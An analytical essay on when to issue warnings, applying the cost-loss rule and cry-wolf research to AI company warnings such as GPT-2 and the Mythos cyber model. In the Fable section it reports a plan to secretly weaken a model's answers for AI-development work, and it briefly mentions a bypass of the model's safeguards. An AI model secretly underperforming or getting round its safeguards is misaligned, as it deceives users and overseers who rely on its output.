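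False alarms can also change how the people who issue warnings behave. Before Hurricane Alicia, which killed 21 people, reached Galveston and Houston in 1983, officials who had ordered evacuations that proved unnecessary decided against recommending another because they were afraid of being wrong again.

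## When to warn and how to state uncertainty

The officials in Galveston and Houston who feared another needless evacuation had to judge how likely a disaster must be to justify a warning. Forecasters have a standard rule for this, which depends only on the cost of protection and the losses it prevents. The rule becomes less reliable if false alarms make people ignore later warnings.

### The cost-loss rule

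Protecting against a danger is worthwhile when its probability p is greater than C/L, where C is the cost of protection and L is the loss it would avoid. Doing nothing costs p × L on average, while protecting costs C whether or not the danger occurs. If boarding up a shop costs 1 and a storm would otherwise do 20 of damage, boarding up is worthwhile when the chance of the storm is above 5%.

A threshold this low produces many false alarms even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Of 20 warnings issued at a 5% chance, 19 will on average be false. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who each lose an hour's work at $10 give up $60 by running to the hill, and a wolf might kill three sheep worth $600 in total. The ratio is 10%, so the boy should have shouted even if he thought a wolf was only 10% likely. Up to nine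 in ten of his warnings could then have been false, but the villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a story from an online forum, the villagers call the boy an alarmist after one quiet day, although he said only that there was a 5% chance of a wolf. One quiet day is almost no evidence against him. Even if his 5% is accurate, there is about a one in twenty chance that 58 such warnings in a row would pass without a wolf.

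### When fewer people respond

The rule assumes that people act on the warning. Suppose a region faces ten disasters, and its forecasters can set either a low or a high threshold for warning.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings issued | 100 | 20 |
| Disasters caught, out of 10 | 9 | 6 |
| False alarm ratio | 91% | 70% |
| Disasters × response, if 80% respond to both | 7.2 | 4.8 |
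| Disasters × response, if 40% respond to the low threshold and 70% to the high one | 3.6 | 4.2 |

Suppose the low threshold gives warning of nine disasters and the high one gives warning of six. If 80% of people respond under either threshold, the low one does as much good as protecting everybody in 7.2 disasters, against 4.8 for the high one. But if the extra false alarms cut the response to 40%, while 70% respond to the rarer warnings, the high threshold does better, by 4.2 to 3.6. The low threshold would need a response of about 47% to match it.

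These figures leave out the cost of obeying. The low threshold adds 80 warnings and catches three more disasters, so each extra warning has a 3.75% chance of being right. If the loss from a disaster is 20 times the cost of obeying, a warning needs at least a 5% chance of being right to be worth obeying, so the extra warnings aren't worth obeying even if everybody does. If the loss is 100 times the cost, they are well worth obeying, and the break-even response rises slightly, to about 51%.

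The evidence on tornadoes doesn't show which threshold would be better. The effect that Trainor and colleagues estimated, applied to the 21-point difference between these two false alarm ratios, would reduce a 70% response to about 45%, just under the break-even. If Lim and colleagues are right that the actual ratio makes no difference, the response would stay at 70% and the low threshold would be much better.

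Roulston and Smith calculated how far an issuer should raise the warning threshold if the cry-wolf effect is strong. In the simplest version of their model, every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common, and the share of people who obey warnings equals the threshold, so 30% obey a forecaster who warns at 30%. Raising the threshold misses some disasters, but more people obey the remaining warnings. If protection costs very little compared with the loss, the best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, and it is still about 58% when protection costs 5% of the loss.

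At that ratio, warning at 5% would save only about 5% of the total loss, because only one person in twenty would obey. Warning at 58% would save about 36%. If everybody obeyed, warning at 5% would save about 90%, so raising the threshold to 58% recovers less than half of the savings lost to the public's impatience.

The UK Met Office, the national weather service, used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather. The plain cost-loss rule would make that look far too high, but Roulston and Smith suggest it may be justified because people don't always obey warnings. They assumed the link between threshold and obedience, though, and they admit that nobody understands it well.

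Raising the threshold also helps much less if the danger is rare. Roulston and Smith ran a second version in which high probabilities are rare, as with extreme weather. If people were also very intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold cut costs by less than 5% compared with the plain rule, because forecasters were rarely confident enough to reach it. An issuer that waited for 60% confidence before warning of an AI catastrophe would probably never warn.

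### A model in which trust rises and falls

Roulston and Smith fixed the public's response in advance, whereas Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022) let it change with the forecasters' record in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*. They simulated 1,000 years of a river that floods a town whenever its highest flow of the year overtops the levees. A forecasting system issues a warning when its estimated chance of a flood exceeds a set threshold.

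The damage after a correct warning depends on how prepared the town is. Preparedness is the average of the town's memory of past floods and its trust in the warnings, each measured from 0 to 1. Memory halves about every 25 years without a flood. Trust rises by 0.1 after a correct warning and falls by 0.1 after a missed flood or a false alarm. A fully prepared town suffers 20% of the damage that an unprepared one would.

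If memory is 0.4 and trust is 0.8, preparedness is 0.6, and a flood with a correct warning causes 38% of the full damage. After three false alarms, trust falls to 0.5 and preparedness to 0.45, and the same flood causes 48% of the full damage, even if memory has not faded.

Very low warning thresholds raised losses in the simulation even when protection cost nothing. In an older model that left out trust, when protection was free it was best to warn almost constantly, something no real forecaster does.

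Trust mattered most where floods were rare. A town with low levees floods often, so its people remember floods and see plenty of correct warnings. A town with high levees forgets its floods and has to rely on trust, which forecasters have few chances to earn. The best warning threshold also depended on whether people resented false alarms or misses more, and this made a bigger difference when forecasts were accurate. Sawada and colleagues conclude that forecasters should improve their accuracy first, then adjust the threshold to the public's reactions.

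Sawada and colleagues built the cry-wolf effect into their simulation's equations, so the simulation can't show that the effect exists. They had no evidence about how much trust matters compared with memory, so they weighted the two equally. But their reasoning about rare floods applies well to AI, where those who issue warnings also have few chances to prove themselves. Since AI forecasts are also poor, better evidence would probably help more than a carefully chosen warning threshold.

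The model assumes that a year with no warning and no flood leaves trust unchanged, which may make recovery look harder than it is. The listener in the earlier Bayesian example gave an issuer credit for staying silent in safe cases. If real audiences do the same, trust could recover without a disaster.

### Giving people the probability

A plain warning applies one threshold to everybody. If the chance of an attack is 8%, a hospital whose cost-loss ratio is 2% should act and a small shop whose ratio is 20% should not, but both hear the same alarm. Roulston and Smith therefore prefer that forecasters publish the probability and let people apply their own ratios, which works only if people can use the number.

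Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. The chance of the loss changed each round and averaged 50%. For some students protection cost 75 tokens, so paying made sense only if the chance was above 75%, and the sensible default was to take the risk. Each student saw the chance, advice based on it, both, or neither.

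| What students saw (protection costs 75) | Took the risk when they should | Paid when they should |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 77% | 22% |
| Advice only | 86% | 62% |
| Probability only | 81% | 88% |
| Both | 83% | 82% |

Advice worked best when it confirmed what students would have done anyway. Probabilities worked much better than advice at getting them to depart from that default, which a warning usually has to do. The pattern was the same when protection cost 25 and the default was to pay.

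False alarms explain part of the difference. The more forecasts students had seen fail, the less often they acted against the default. This happened with both kinds of forecast, but the effect was more than one and a half times as strong for advice alone. A student who is told to pay and then sees no loss may feel that the advice was wrong, whereas a student who saw "80%" knows to expect no loss one time in five. In a second study, Bolton and Katok explained to some students how they had calculated the advice, which reduced the cry-wolf effect a little but did not significantly increase the share of correct decisions.

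Field researchers mostly agree that probabilities help. *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, a systematic review, concludes that ordinary people can use probabilities if forecasters present them well, and that doing so generally improves their decisions.

However, the dangers in AI warnings tend to have small probabilities and severe consequences, and such risks are the hardest to convey. In the focus-group study *Absolute risk representation in cardiovascular disease prevention*, most patients who saw a 16% risk of heart disease on its own thought it was safe because it wasn't 75% or 80%. They became concerned when they got more information, such as how their risk compared with other people's. Bolton and Katok's students didn't face this problem because the alarming probabilities in the expensive version of their game were all above 75%.

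*The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response* (Taylor, Summers and colleagues, 2023) tested British wind warnings on 550 people in London and in Yorkshire and the Humber. The Met Office combines likelihood and impact in a single colour, so an amber warning can mean that moderate disruption is likely or that severe damage is possible but unlikely. Among people who saw this information, the unlikely but severe amber warning got the lowest ratings for concern, trust and intention to act. They also rated its possible impact as less severe, although the warning had described it as more severe.

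People can reasonably worry less about unlikely harms, but losing trust in forecasters who call them unlikely is more of a problem because it penalizes candor. People may believe an AI company less if it says "this probably won't happen, but it would be very bad" than if it says only that it would be very bad. Leeds University Business School's *Using categories to communicate risk information* (2026) recommends telling people how to respond to such warnings, for example by staying updated rather than taking immediate action.

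That advice also fits the cost-loss rule, because a cheaper response has a lower threshold. Suppose an attack would cause a hospital a loss of 20. Checking its backups costs 0.1 and would avoid half the loss, so the threshold is 0.1/10, or 1%. Taking systems offline costs 1 and would avoid the whole loss, so the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. At a 3% chance of attack, the hospital should check its backups and leave its systems running, but it couldn't work that out from a warning only to "be prepared."

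### What maps and colours add

US tornado warnings currently show a polygon on a map, and people are either inside it or outside. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* (Qin, Joslyn and colleagues, 2024) compared the plain polygon with five designs that showed how the chance of a tornado varied within it. People who saw the probabilities understood the danger better and trusted the warning more.

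Seeing probabilities improved people's decisions only in some conditions. When the polygon's edge marked a 10% chance, people who saw probabilities made better choices about sheltering where the risk was high and worse ones where it was low, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. When the edge marked about 30%, probabilities gave better results overall. In interviews, people who had experienced tornadoes said they wouldn't shelter at 10%, but would look for more information and tell others. So a low probability can produce a useful response that a study of sheltering alone would not measure.

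Two of the five designs used colour, which caused several misunderstandings. Joslyn, Savelli and colleagues (2020) described the main ones in an earlier report on this research, *The Impact of Color-Coded Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses*. People who saw colours overestimated the chance of a tornado and tended to confuse its likelihood with its severity. The Leeds researchers found that a notable minority of British residents mixed up yellow and amber.

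Colours can also reassure too much. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports that two of the six people who saw a traffic-light scale in interviews volunteered that green might make others stop taking care. The sample is very small, but the worry is plausible for any AI risk scale with a green level, since a company would like customers to read green as "safe".

For a master's thesis, *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings*, Fields (2025) showed 347 people a warning drawn either as a plain red polygon or as one shaded by probability. Each person saw it with their own location at the near end of the warned area, then the middle, then the far end. Averaged over the three locations, the results seem at first to favour the plain polygon. People who saw it were readier to act at once (4.13 against 3.77 on a five-point scale) and thought a tornado was more likely to hit them.

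But the shading's effect varied by location, which the average doesn't show. At the nearest location, people who saw the shading rated a hit as more likely than the others did (6.50 against 5.58 out of 7), and at the farthest they rated it as less likely (3.50 against 4.70). A probability map is meant to produce this difference. Fields partly attributes the falling ratings to repeated exposure. Distance from the storm is a simpler explanation, but the experiment can't separate the two because everyone saw the three locations in the same order.

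Fields also reports that people who were more tired of warnings trusted forecasters more, which would count against the cry-wolf effect, but this result may be backwards. The question asked people how strongly they agreed that repeated false alarms made them trust forecasters less, so a high score means low trust. Fields describes reversing the scores on two similar questions but not on this one.

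### Who sets the threshold for an AI warning

The cost-loss rule needs a probability, and issuers of AI warnings rarely have a good one. Weather forecasters can compare their figures with thousands of past storms. A company that wants to know how likely its model is to help somebody attack a water utility has few or no past cases, and could honestly believe anything from 1% to 20%. If the threshold for warning is 5%, that range could justify either warning or staying silent. Outsiders also couldn't check a stated figure quickly. An issuer that warned five times a year, each time at 5%, could go more than eleven years without the harm occurring before anyone had good grounds to call its figure too high.

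People can shade their estimates even when they have nothing to sell. Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024), in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, gave weather professionals in Southeast Asia the numerical chance of an impact and asked them to place it on a warning chart. Across two studies with 363 participants, the professionals tended to choose a higher likelihood category for a severe impact than for a mild one with the same chance. The effect varied by country and study, but in every country participants who judged an impact more severe also rated it more likely. This is probably because understating a severe danger seems worse than overstating it.

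Inflating the probability p of a disaster because the loss L would be large counts severity twice in the cost-loss rule. A large L already lowers the threshold for warning, and an inflated p is then more likely to exceed it. A researcher who believes that an AI disaster would be terrible could do this in good faith.

The rule also assumes that the same party pays C and avoids L. The August letter urged hospitals to prepare for attacks. The hospitals would pay for the preparation and their patients would suffer from an attack, while the AI companies that signed would bear little of the cost or the harm. If the remedy is to delay a new model, the company pays. Suppose the delay costs the company 10 and prevents a loss of 200, of which the company would bear 20 through lawsuits and lost customers. The threshold is 10/200, or 5%, for society, but 10/20, or 50%, for a company that counts only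 its own losses.

An issuer that cares about the public can still warn too often or too rarely if it also weighs its own interests. Suppose it counts everybody's costs and losses, with C at 1 and L at 20, but also counts a gain to itself of 0.8 from each warning, perhaps through sales or influence. Its threshold falls from 5% to 0.2/20, or 1%. If each warning instead costs it 3 in lost business, the threshold rises to 4/20, or 20%. A cyber agency that is blamed for attacks it missed, but seldom for false alarms, also has a reason to lower its threshold.

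Nobody could show this from a single warning. Each of the 80 extra warnings in the earlier example had a 3.75% chance of being right. An issuer who benefits from alarm can put the loss at 100 times the cost, which makes the threshold 1% and justifies all 80 warnings, while an issuer who benefits from silence can put it at only 20 times the cost, which makes the threshold 5% and justifies none. Both positions are reasonable because hardly anyone can estimate the loss from an AI disaster to within a factor of five. Afterwards, the silent issuer can also point out that nothing happened in 77 of the 80 cases.

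Stating a probability would help less in AI risk warnings than it did in Bolton and Katok's game, because a company with a large stake can choose a convenient number from the range it honestly believes. Outsiders could at least check its numbers against what happened over many warnings.

Bias would be easier to see across topics than over time. A company might warn at a 1% chance about attacks that its security products help to stop, yet wait for 20% before warning about a flaw that would delay its next model. Neither decision would look wrong on its own, but the difference would be hard to explain except by the company's interests, unless the costs or losses differed just as much. To compare the thresholds, outsiders would need to know which dangers the company considered but chose not to mention. Publishing the criteria for warnings in advance, which a later section covers, would make this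 easier.

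## How warnings from AI companies have been received and borne out

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only a much smaller version. It said it was worried about "malicious applications" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Critics of AI companies still cite the episode as the classic false alarm.

### GPT-2, the standard example

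OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to generate fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media, as it explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) in May 2019, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

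Critics attacked the decision long before anyone could know the outcome. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created a popular programming library for AI, called it a fear-mongering publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave the magazine another reason for the caution. He argued that if researchers ever build AI as able as people, they will need past examples of how to handle dangerous research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Such practice is useful even if the model turns out to be harmless, but most people who read that a company was holding back a dangerous model wouldn't have understood it as practice.

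By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" of GPT-2. People had discussed using the model for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had seen no sign that anyone had done so. Its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate how credible the model's writing seemed. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, the next largest 6.72 and the one below that 6.07. Holding back the largest would therefore have achieved little. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

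Keeping GPT-2 secret could only have delayed its spread. According to a history by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several researchers reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI.

GPT-2 probably became the standard example because it is one of the few AI warnings with a visible outcome. Anyone could download the full model from November 2019, and the flood of fake news OpenAI had feared didn't come. The warning was a false alarm about GPT-2, but that is weaker evidence of bad judgment, because delaying a research model for nine months has such minor drawbacks that even a small chance of serious harm would justify it. However, OpenAI gave no probability, so outsiders can't tell whether it thought serious misuse 5% or 50% likely. GPT-2's harmlessness also doesn't refute OpenAI's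 prediction that misuse would become likelier as the models' writing improved.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, now agrees with the critics about the danger. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the fear "a misplaced worry", though he credited it with leading OpenAI to release models step by step and learn from each one. He published this on 26 April 2026, nineteen days after Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, announced that it was withholding a model. Altman didn't mention Anthropic, but he had an obvious interest in presenting withholding models as a mistake the industry had already learned from. Anthropic's critics could also point out that Clark and Dario Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI in 2019, later co-founded Anthropic.

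### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

Anthropic didn't fully control when the public heard of Claude Mythos Preview, because Fortune reported the model's existence in March 2026 after a data leak, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It wrote that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Mythos had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also warned that other developers would have similar models before long, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

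Anthropic withheld the model and most of its findings from the public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their own software first. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use, gave $4 million to open-source security groups and committed to reporting publicly within 90 days.

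As evidence, Anthropic described three examples of flaws that developers had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Mythos had also linked several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into a method for taking complete control of a machine. Outsiders could check all three examples, though Anthropic had picked its best ones.

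Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its descriptions of flaws that nobody had fixed yet. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a text. Any change to the text changes the hash, and nobody can work out the text from the hash, so the descriptions stay secret. Once developers fix a flaw, Anthropic can release its description, and anybody can recalculate the hash to confirm that the company had the same description in April. But a hash doesn't show that a flaw is serious, or even real, and Anthropic could quietly withhold its descriptions of findings that turned out to be wrong.

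*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, called the limited release "exactly the kind of responsible disclosure" that researchers had long wanted, but complained about how little the public could see. By June the blog was harsher. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) described something "fishy" in the data and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem.

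### Whether Mythos could do what Anthropic said

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran its own checks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

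The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Tom Quinn, a reporter for the technology site DIGIT, wrote that it was still unclear whether Mythos posed the threat that Anthropic described. In May, a newer version completed both of the institute's simulations, including one that the earlier version had failed to complete. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) adds that the institute had shortened its estimate of how long AI hacking ability takes to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both outpaced even the February estimate.

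In June, the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It separates finding a flaw from building an exploit, meaning a working attack that uses the flaw. The April announcement had treated these two abilities together. The jump was clear for exploits. Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5). Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good, partly because several published comparisons used an early version of Mythos, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

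The evidence on finding flaws is mixed. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for an enormous search at the time, so the rise could come from the extra searching as well as from a better model. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. The comparison is a bit unfair, because AISLE had shown its models the relevant code, and finding that code among millions of lines is much of the work. AISLE replied that small models are cheap enough to run over everything.

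The data-transfer program curl was a harder test because its code had already been very heavily checked. Its maintainers had used several AI tools on it before Mythos examined it. Of the five problems Mythos reported, one was a real security flaw, and it was minor. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

The strongest evidence is therefore for the ability that Anthropic said had worried it most, turning software flaws into complete attacks. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave this ability as one of the main reasons for Mythos's limited release. Mythos built 181 usable attacks from a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, while Anthropic's earlier flagship model built two.

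### The charge that fear is marketing

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry bends the rules to suit itself. Strict safety rules cost a small start-up far more, relative to its income, than they cost a company of Anthropic's size, so scaring legislators into passing them could help Anthropic keep rivals out. Other critics say that calling a model dangerous makes it sound powerful, which appeals to customers and investors.

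Some defenders of the companies that issue warnings argue that if fear sold AI, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek would use it too, and they mostly haven't. But fear could help Anthropic without helping every company. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, by the analyst Ben Thompson, argues that Anthropic attracts researchers by offering them the chance to build something momentous and to be the people who care about its dangers. Meta, which gave its models away for years, would have gained nothing by calling them too dangerous to share. Self-interest could therefore explain Meta's silence about as easily as Anthropic's warnings.

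Another reply is that warnings would cluster around fundraising if they were advertisements, and they don't. Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on how good AI could be for the world, in 2024 while Anthropic was raising money. That is only one essay, and the timing in 2026 fits this reply less well. Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock listing less than two months after the Mythos warning, and released a public version of the model just over a week after filing. But some overlap is likely by chance. A company that raises money twice a year, with three months of talks each time, is raising money half the time, so about half its warnings would fall in a fundraising period even if it ignored fundraising when timing them. Showing a pattern in either direction would require a list of all the warnings and all the funding rounds.

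The best reply is that the delay was a costly signal, because a company that didn't believe its own warning would have sold Mythos at once rather than give up the revenue. But how much revenue Anthropic gave up is disputed. Lee's Bloomberg column *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (2026) reported a growing suspicion that Anthropic limited the release because it didn't have the computers to serve more customers. Anthropic said that safety was the only reason, but its services had become known for being unreliable. If it couldn't have served the extra customers, it gave up very little by turning them away.

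Anthropic's pricing fits the suspicion. In April, it set the price of Mythos Preview, once the free credits ran out, at $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. In June, the public version, Claude Fable 5, cost $10 and $50. Anthropic may well have cut the price by 60% because it had found more computers or a cheaper way to run the model.

Other facts don't fit well with the idea that Anthropic limited the release only because it was short of computers. A company in that position that cared only about money would have sold access to the highest bidders instead of promising security teams up to $100 million of free use. Fable also came with filters that annoyed paying customers by sending risky questions on hacking and biology to an older model. Anthropic had written in April that it wanted to release models of this kind once it had better safeguards,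 which is roughly what it did. The limited release was probably both convenient and sincere, in which case it is real but fairly weak evidence that Anthropic believed its warnings. Anthropic's internal figures on its spare computing power that spring would help settle the matter, but outsiders don't have them.

The accusations also partly conflict. If Anthropic couldn't serve the customers it already had, it had little reason to frighten people into becoming customers, though it could still have wanted to impress investors.

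On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such models. Eighteen days later it released Fable. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune that the company had become more confident in its guardrails. The improvement may have been real, since outside testers and the US and British governments had spent weeks trying to break the safeguards before the launch. But an outsider who believed the May statement would have expected Anthropic to wait longer.

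### When the government believed the warning

Three days after Fable's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version for approved partners. A US official confirmed that the letter containing the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* dates the return of access to 1 July.

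Anthropic had gained in April from describing Mythos as exceptional, but in June its interest was in presenting Fable as ordinary. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had apparently learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It argued that people had used this method only to find a few minor flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. It also argued that Fable, with its safeguards, was no riskier than models that other companies already sold.

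The April and June statements can both be true, because Anthropic's main fear was that Mythos could build complete attacks, and the reported trick did not produce one. But each time, the company emphasised what suited its interests. A reader who suspects that bias led Anthropic to overstate the risk in April has the same reason to suspect that it understated the risk in June.

The order is also evidence against the idea that Anthropic warns in order to get rules that suit it, since the company lost its best product for almost three weeks while preparing for a stock listing. Anthropic could still have had such a plan and failed. It had long argued that governments should be able to block unsafe models, and it repeated this in June while objecting that the order wasn't transparent, fair or based on technical facts.

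Thompson thinks Anthropic is sincere, and he finds this more worrying than cynicism. One of his examples is from the Fable launch, when Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days, even for businesses whose data it had promised not to keep. Anthropic said it needed the data to catch misuse. Thompson expects it to eventually train models on the data, although the company says it won't. Anthropic also says the policy hurts its business because customers dislike it, so the decision can look like either a sacrifice or an attempt to get more data.

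The other example is harder to defend. Anthropic planned to secretly weaken Fable's answers when people used it for work on building advanced language models, arguing that speeding up other developers was dangerous. After objections, it agreed to send such requests to an older model and tell the user. Anthropic estimated that this work made up only about 0.03% of Fable's traffic, but the original plan, defended on safety grounds, would have given its competitors a worse product without telling them.

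### What happened to the flaws

In a progress report of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mythos had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read) and rated 6,202 of the flaws there as high or critical in severity. Anthropic and six independent security firms had checked 1,752 of these, and judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be as serious as Mythos had rated them.

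About nine in ten of the alarms were real flaws, but more than a third of all the alarms were either less serious than the model had rated them or not flaws at all. If the checked alarms are typical of the rest, the 6,202 would include about 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic didn't explain how it chose which alarms to check first, and if the checkers started with the most convincing ones, the true figure is lower.

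Finding flaws was much easier than fixing them. By that date developers had fixed 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic noted that developers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw and that some do so without announcing it, but it admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

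*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reviews Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws about five months after the April announcement. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about such flaws, so he too has something to gain from this debate.

| Stage | Findings | Share of all findings |
|---|---|---|
| All findings that Anthropic counted | 26,153 | 100% |
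| Entered in the public ledger | 2,736 | 10.5% |
| Reported to developers, no confirmed fix | 2,096 | 8.0% |
| Withdrawn or duplicate | 247 | 0.9% |
| In the ledger, not yet reported | 191 | 0.7% |
| Fixed | 202 | 0.8% |

Anthropic had withdrawn more findings than developers had fixed, which made Garrity doubt the company's claim that about nine in ten findings were real. Of the flaws that both Claude and the developers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the developers 51.3%. Developers may be inclined to play down flaws in their own work, but the security firms that Anthropic chose had also found Claude's ratings too high. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, while its ledger showed 202.

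The gap between reported and fixed flaws has since widened. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported a newer VulnCheck count of 217 flaws fixed and 4,866 others reported to developers. Reports had more than doubled, while fixes had risen by 15. Garrity still considers AI tools very valuable for finding flaws, but he complains that Anthropic's published numbers don't add up.

### Scoring the warning against the attacks

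*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the number of software flaws publicly recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 in November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. Yet attackers were exploiting only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. Among flaws discovered by AI, the share was about 1% in July, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026).

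If the share of flaws that were exploited held steady at 1.4% while the total number of flaws more than doubled, then the number exploited also more than doubled, to about 1,400. Sceptics can cite the steady percentage as proof that the danger was exaggerated, but defenders have to deal with the larger number of exploited flaws.

Google's security researchers count far fewer exploited flaws, presumably because they demand stronger evidence, but their count is also rising. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in the whole of 2025. The monthly average rose by two-thirds, from about 11 to about 18. Recorded flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. The original report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), found that AI was measurably changing how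 fast flaws are discovered and exploited.

The attacks weren't quite the kind Anthropic had stressed, though. Its April announcement was mostly about zero-days, flaws that the software's own developers don't know about. Google attributed the rise in 2026 to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks, not to a flood of new zero-days. Its researchers thought criminals might be using AI to compare versions of a program from before and after a repair, work out what had been fixed and attack people who hadn't updated yet. This fits the British cyber agency's finding in November that attacks had increased markedly but used no new kinds of weakness. It also suggests that Project Glasswing has an uncomfortable side effect, because every repair it prompts shows attackers where a flaw used to be.

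| Anthropic's claim in April | What the evidence shows | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos is a leap in building attacks | About seven months ahead of trend; first to complete the British simulation | Hit |
| Mythos is a leap in finding flaws | Many more flaws found, but with far more spending; one minor flaw in curl | Unclear |
| It has found thousands of serious flaws | About 90% of those checked were real, and about 60% were serious | Hit, with the severity overstated |
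| Others will soon have similar models | GPT-5.5 was close to an early version of Mythos by June | Hit |
| The consequences could be severe | More attacks, and faster ones, mostly on known flaws | Can't be scored |

### Why the same record gets opposite verdicts

People who call the Mythos warning correct are mostly judging the claims about what the model could do, while those who call it a false alarm are mostly judging the claim about consequences in the last row. Anthropic didn't say how severe the consequences could be or when they might occur. An attack that closed hospitals would have confirmed the warning, but a year without one can't refute it, because "could" covers a 2% chance as well as a 60% one. Issuers earn little credit for a warning that no outcome can contradict, even if it comes true.

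Precautions make it even harder to judge whether a warning was right. Suppose two people each thought in April that there was a 50% chance that Mythos would cause a disaster by December if nobody took precautions. In December, both agree that no disaster has happened. The first believes that the precautions would have prevented 90% of disasters, so she expected no disaster whether or not the danger was real, and her estimate that it was real falls only to 47%. The second believes that the precautions would have prevented 10%, so his estimate falls to 9%. They started with the same opinion, saw the same events and reasoned correctly, but they now disagree about whether Anthropic raised a false alarm.

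They disagree about whether the precautions worked, and some evidence supports the second person. Few repairs have been confirmed, and most of the flaws that Mythos found in open-source software were apparently still there in the autumn, yet no disaster had followed. Sceptics also point out that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which did about as well as the early version of Mythos on many tests, to the public without a catastrophe.

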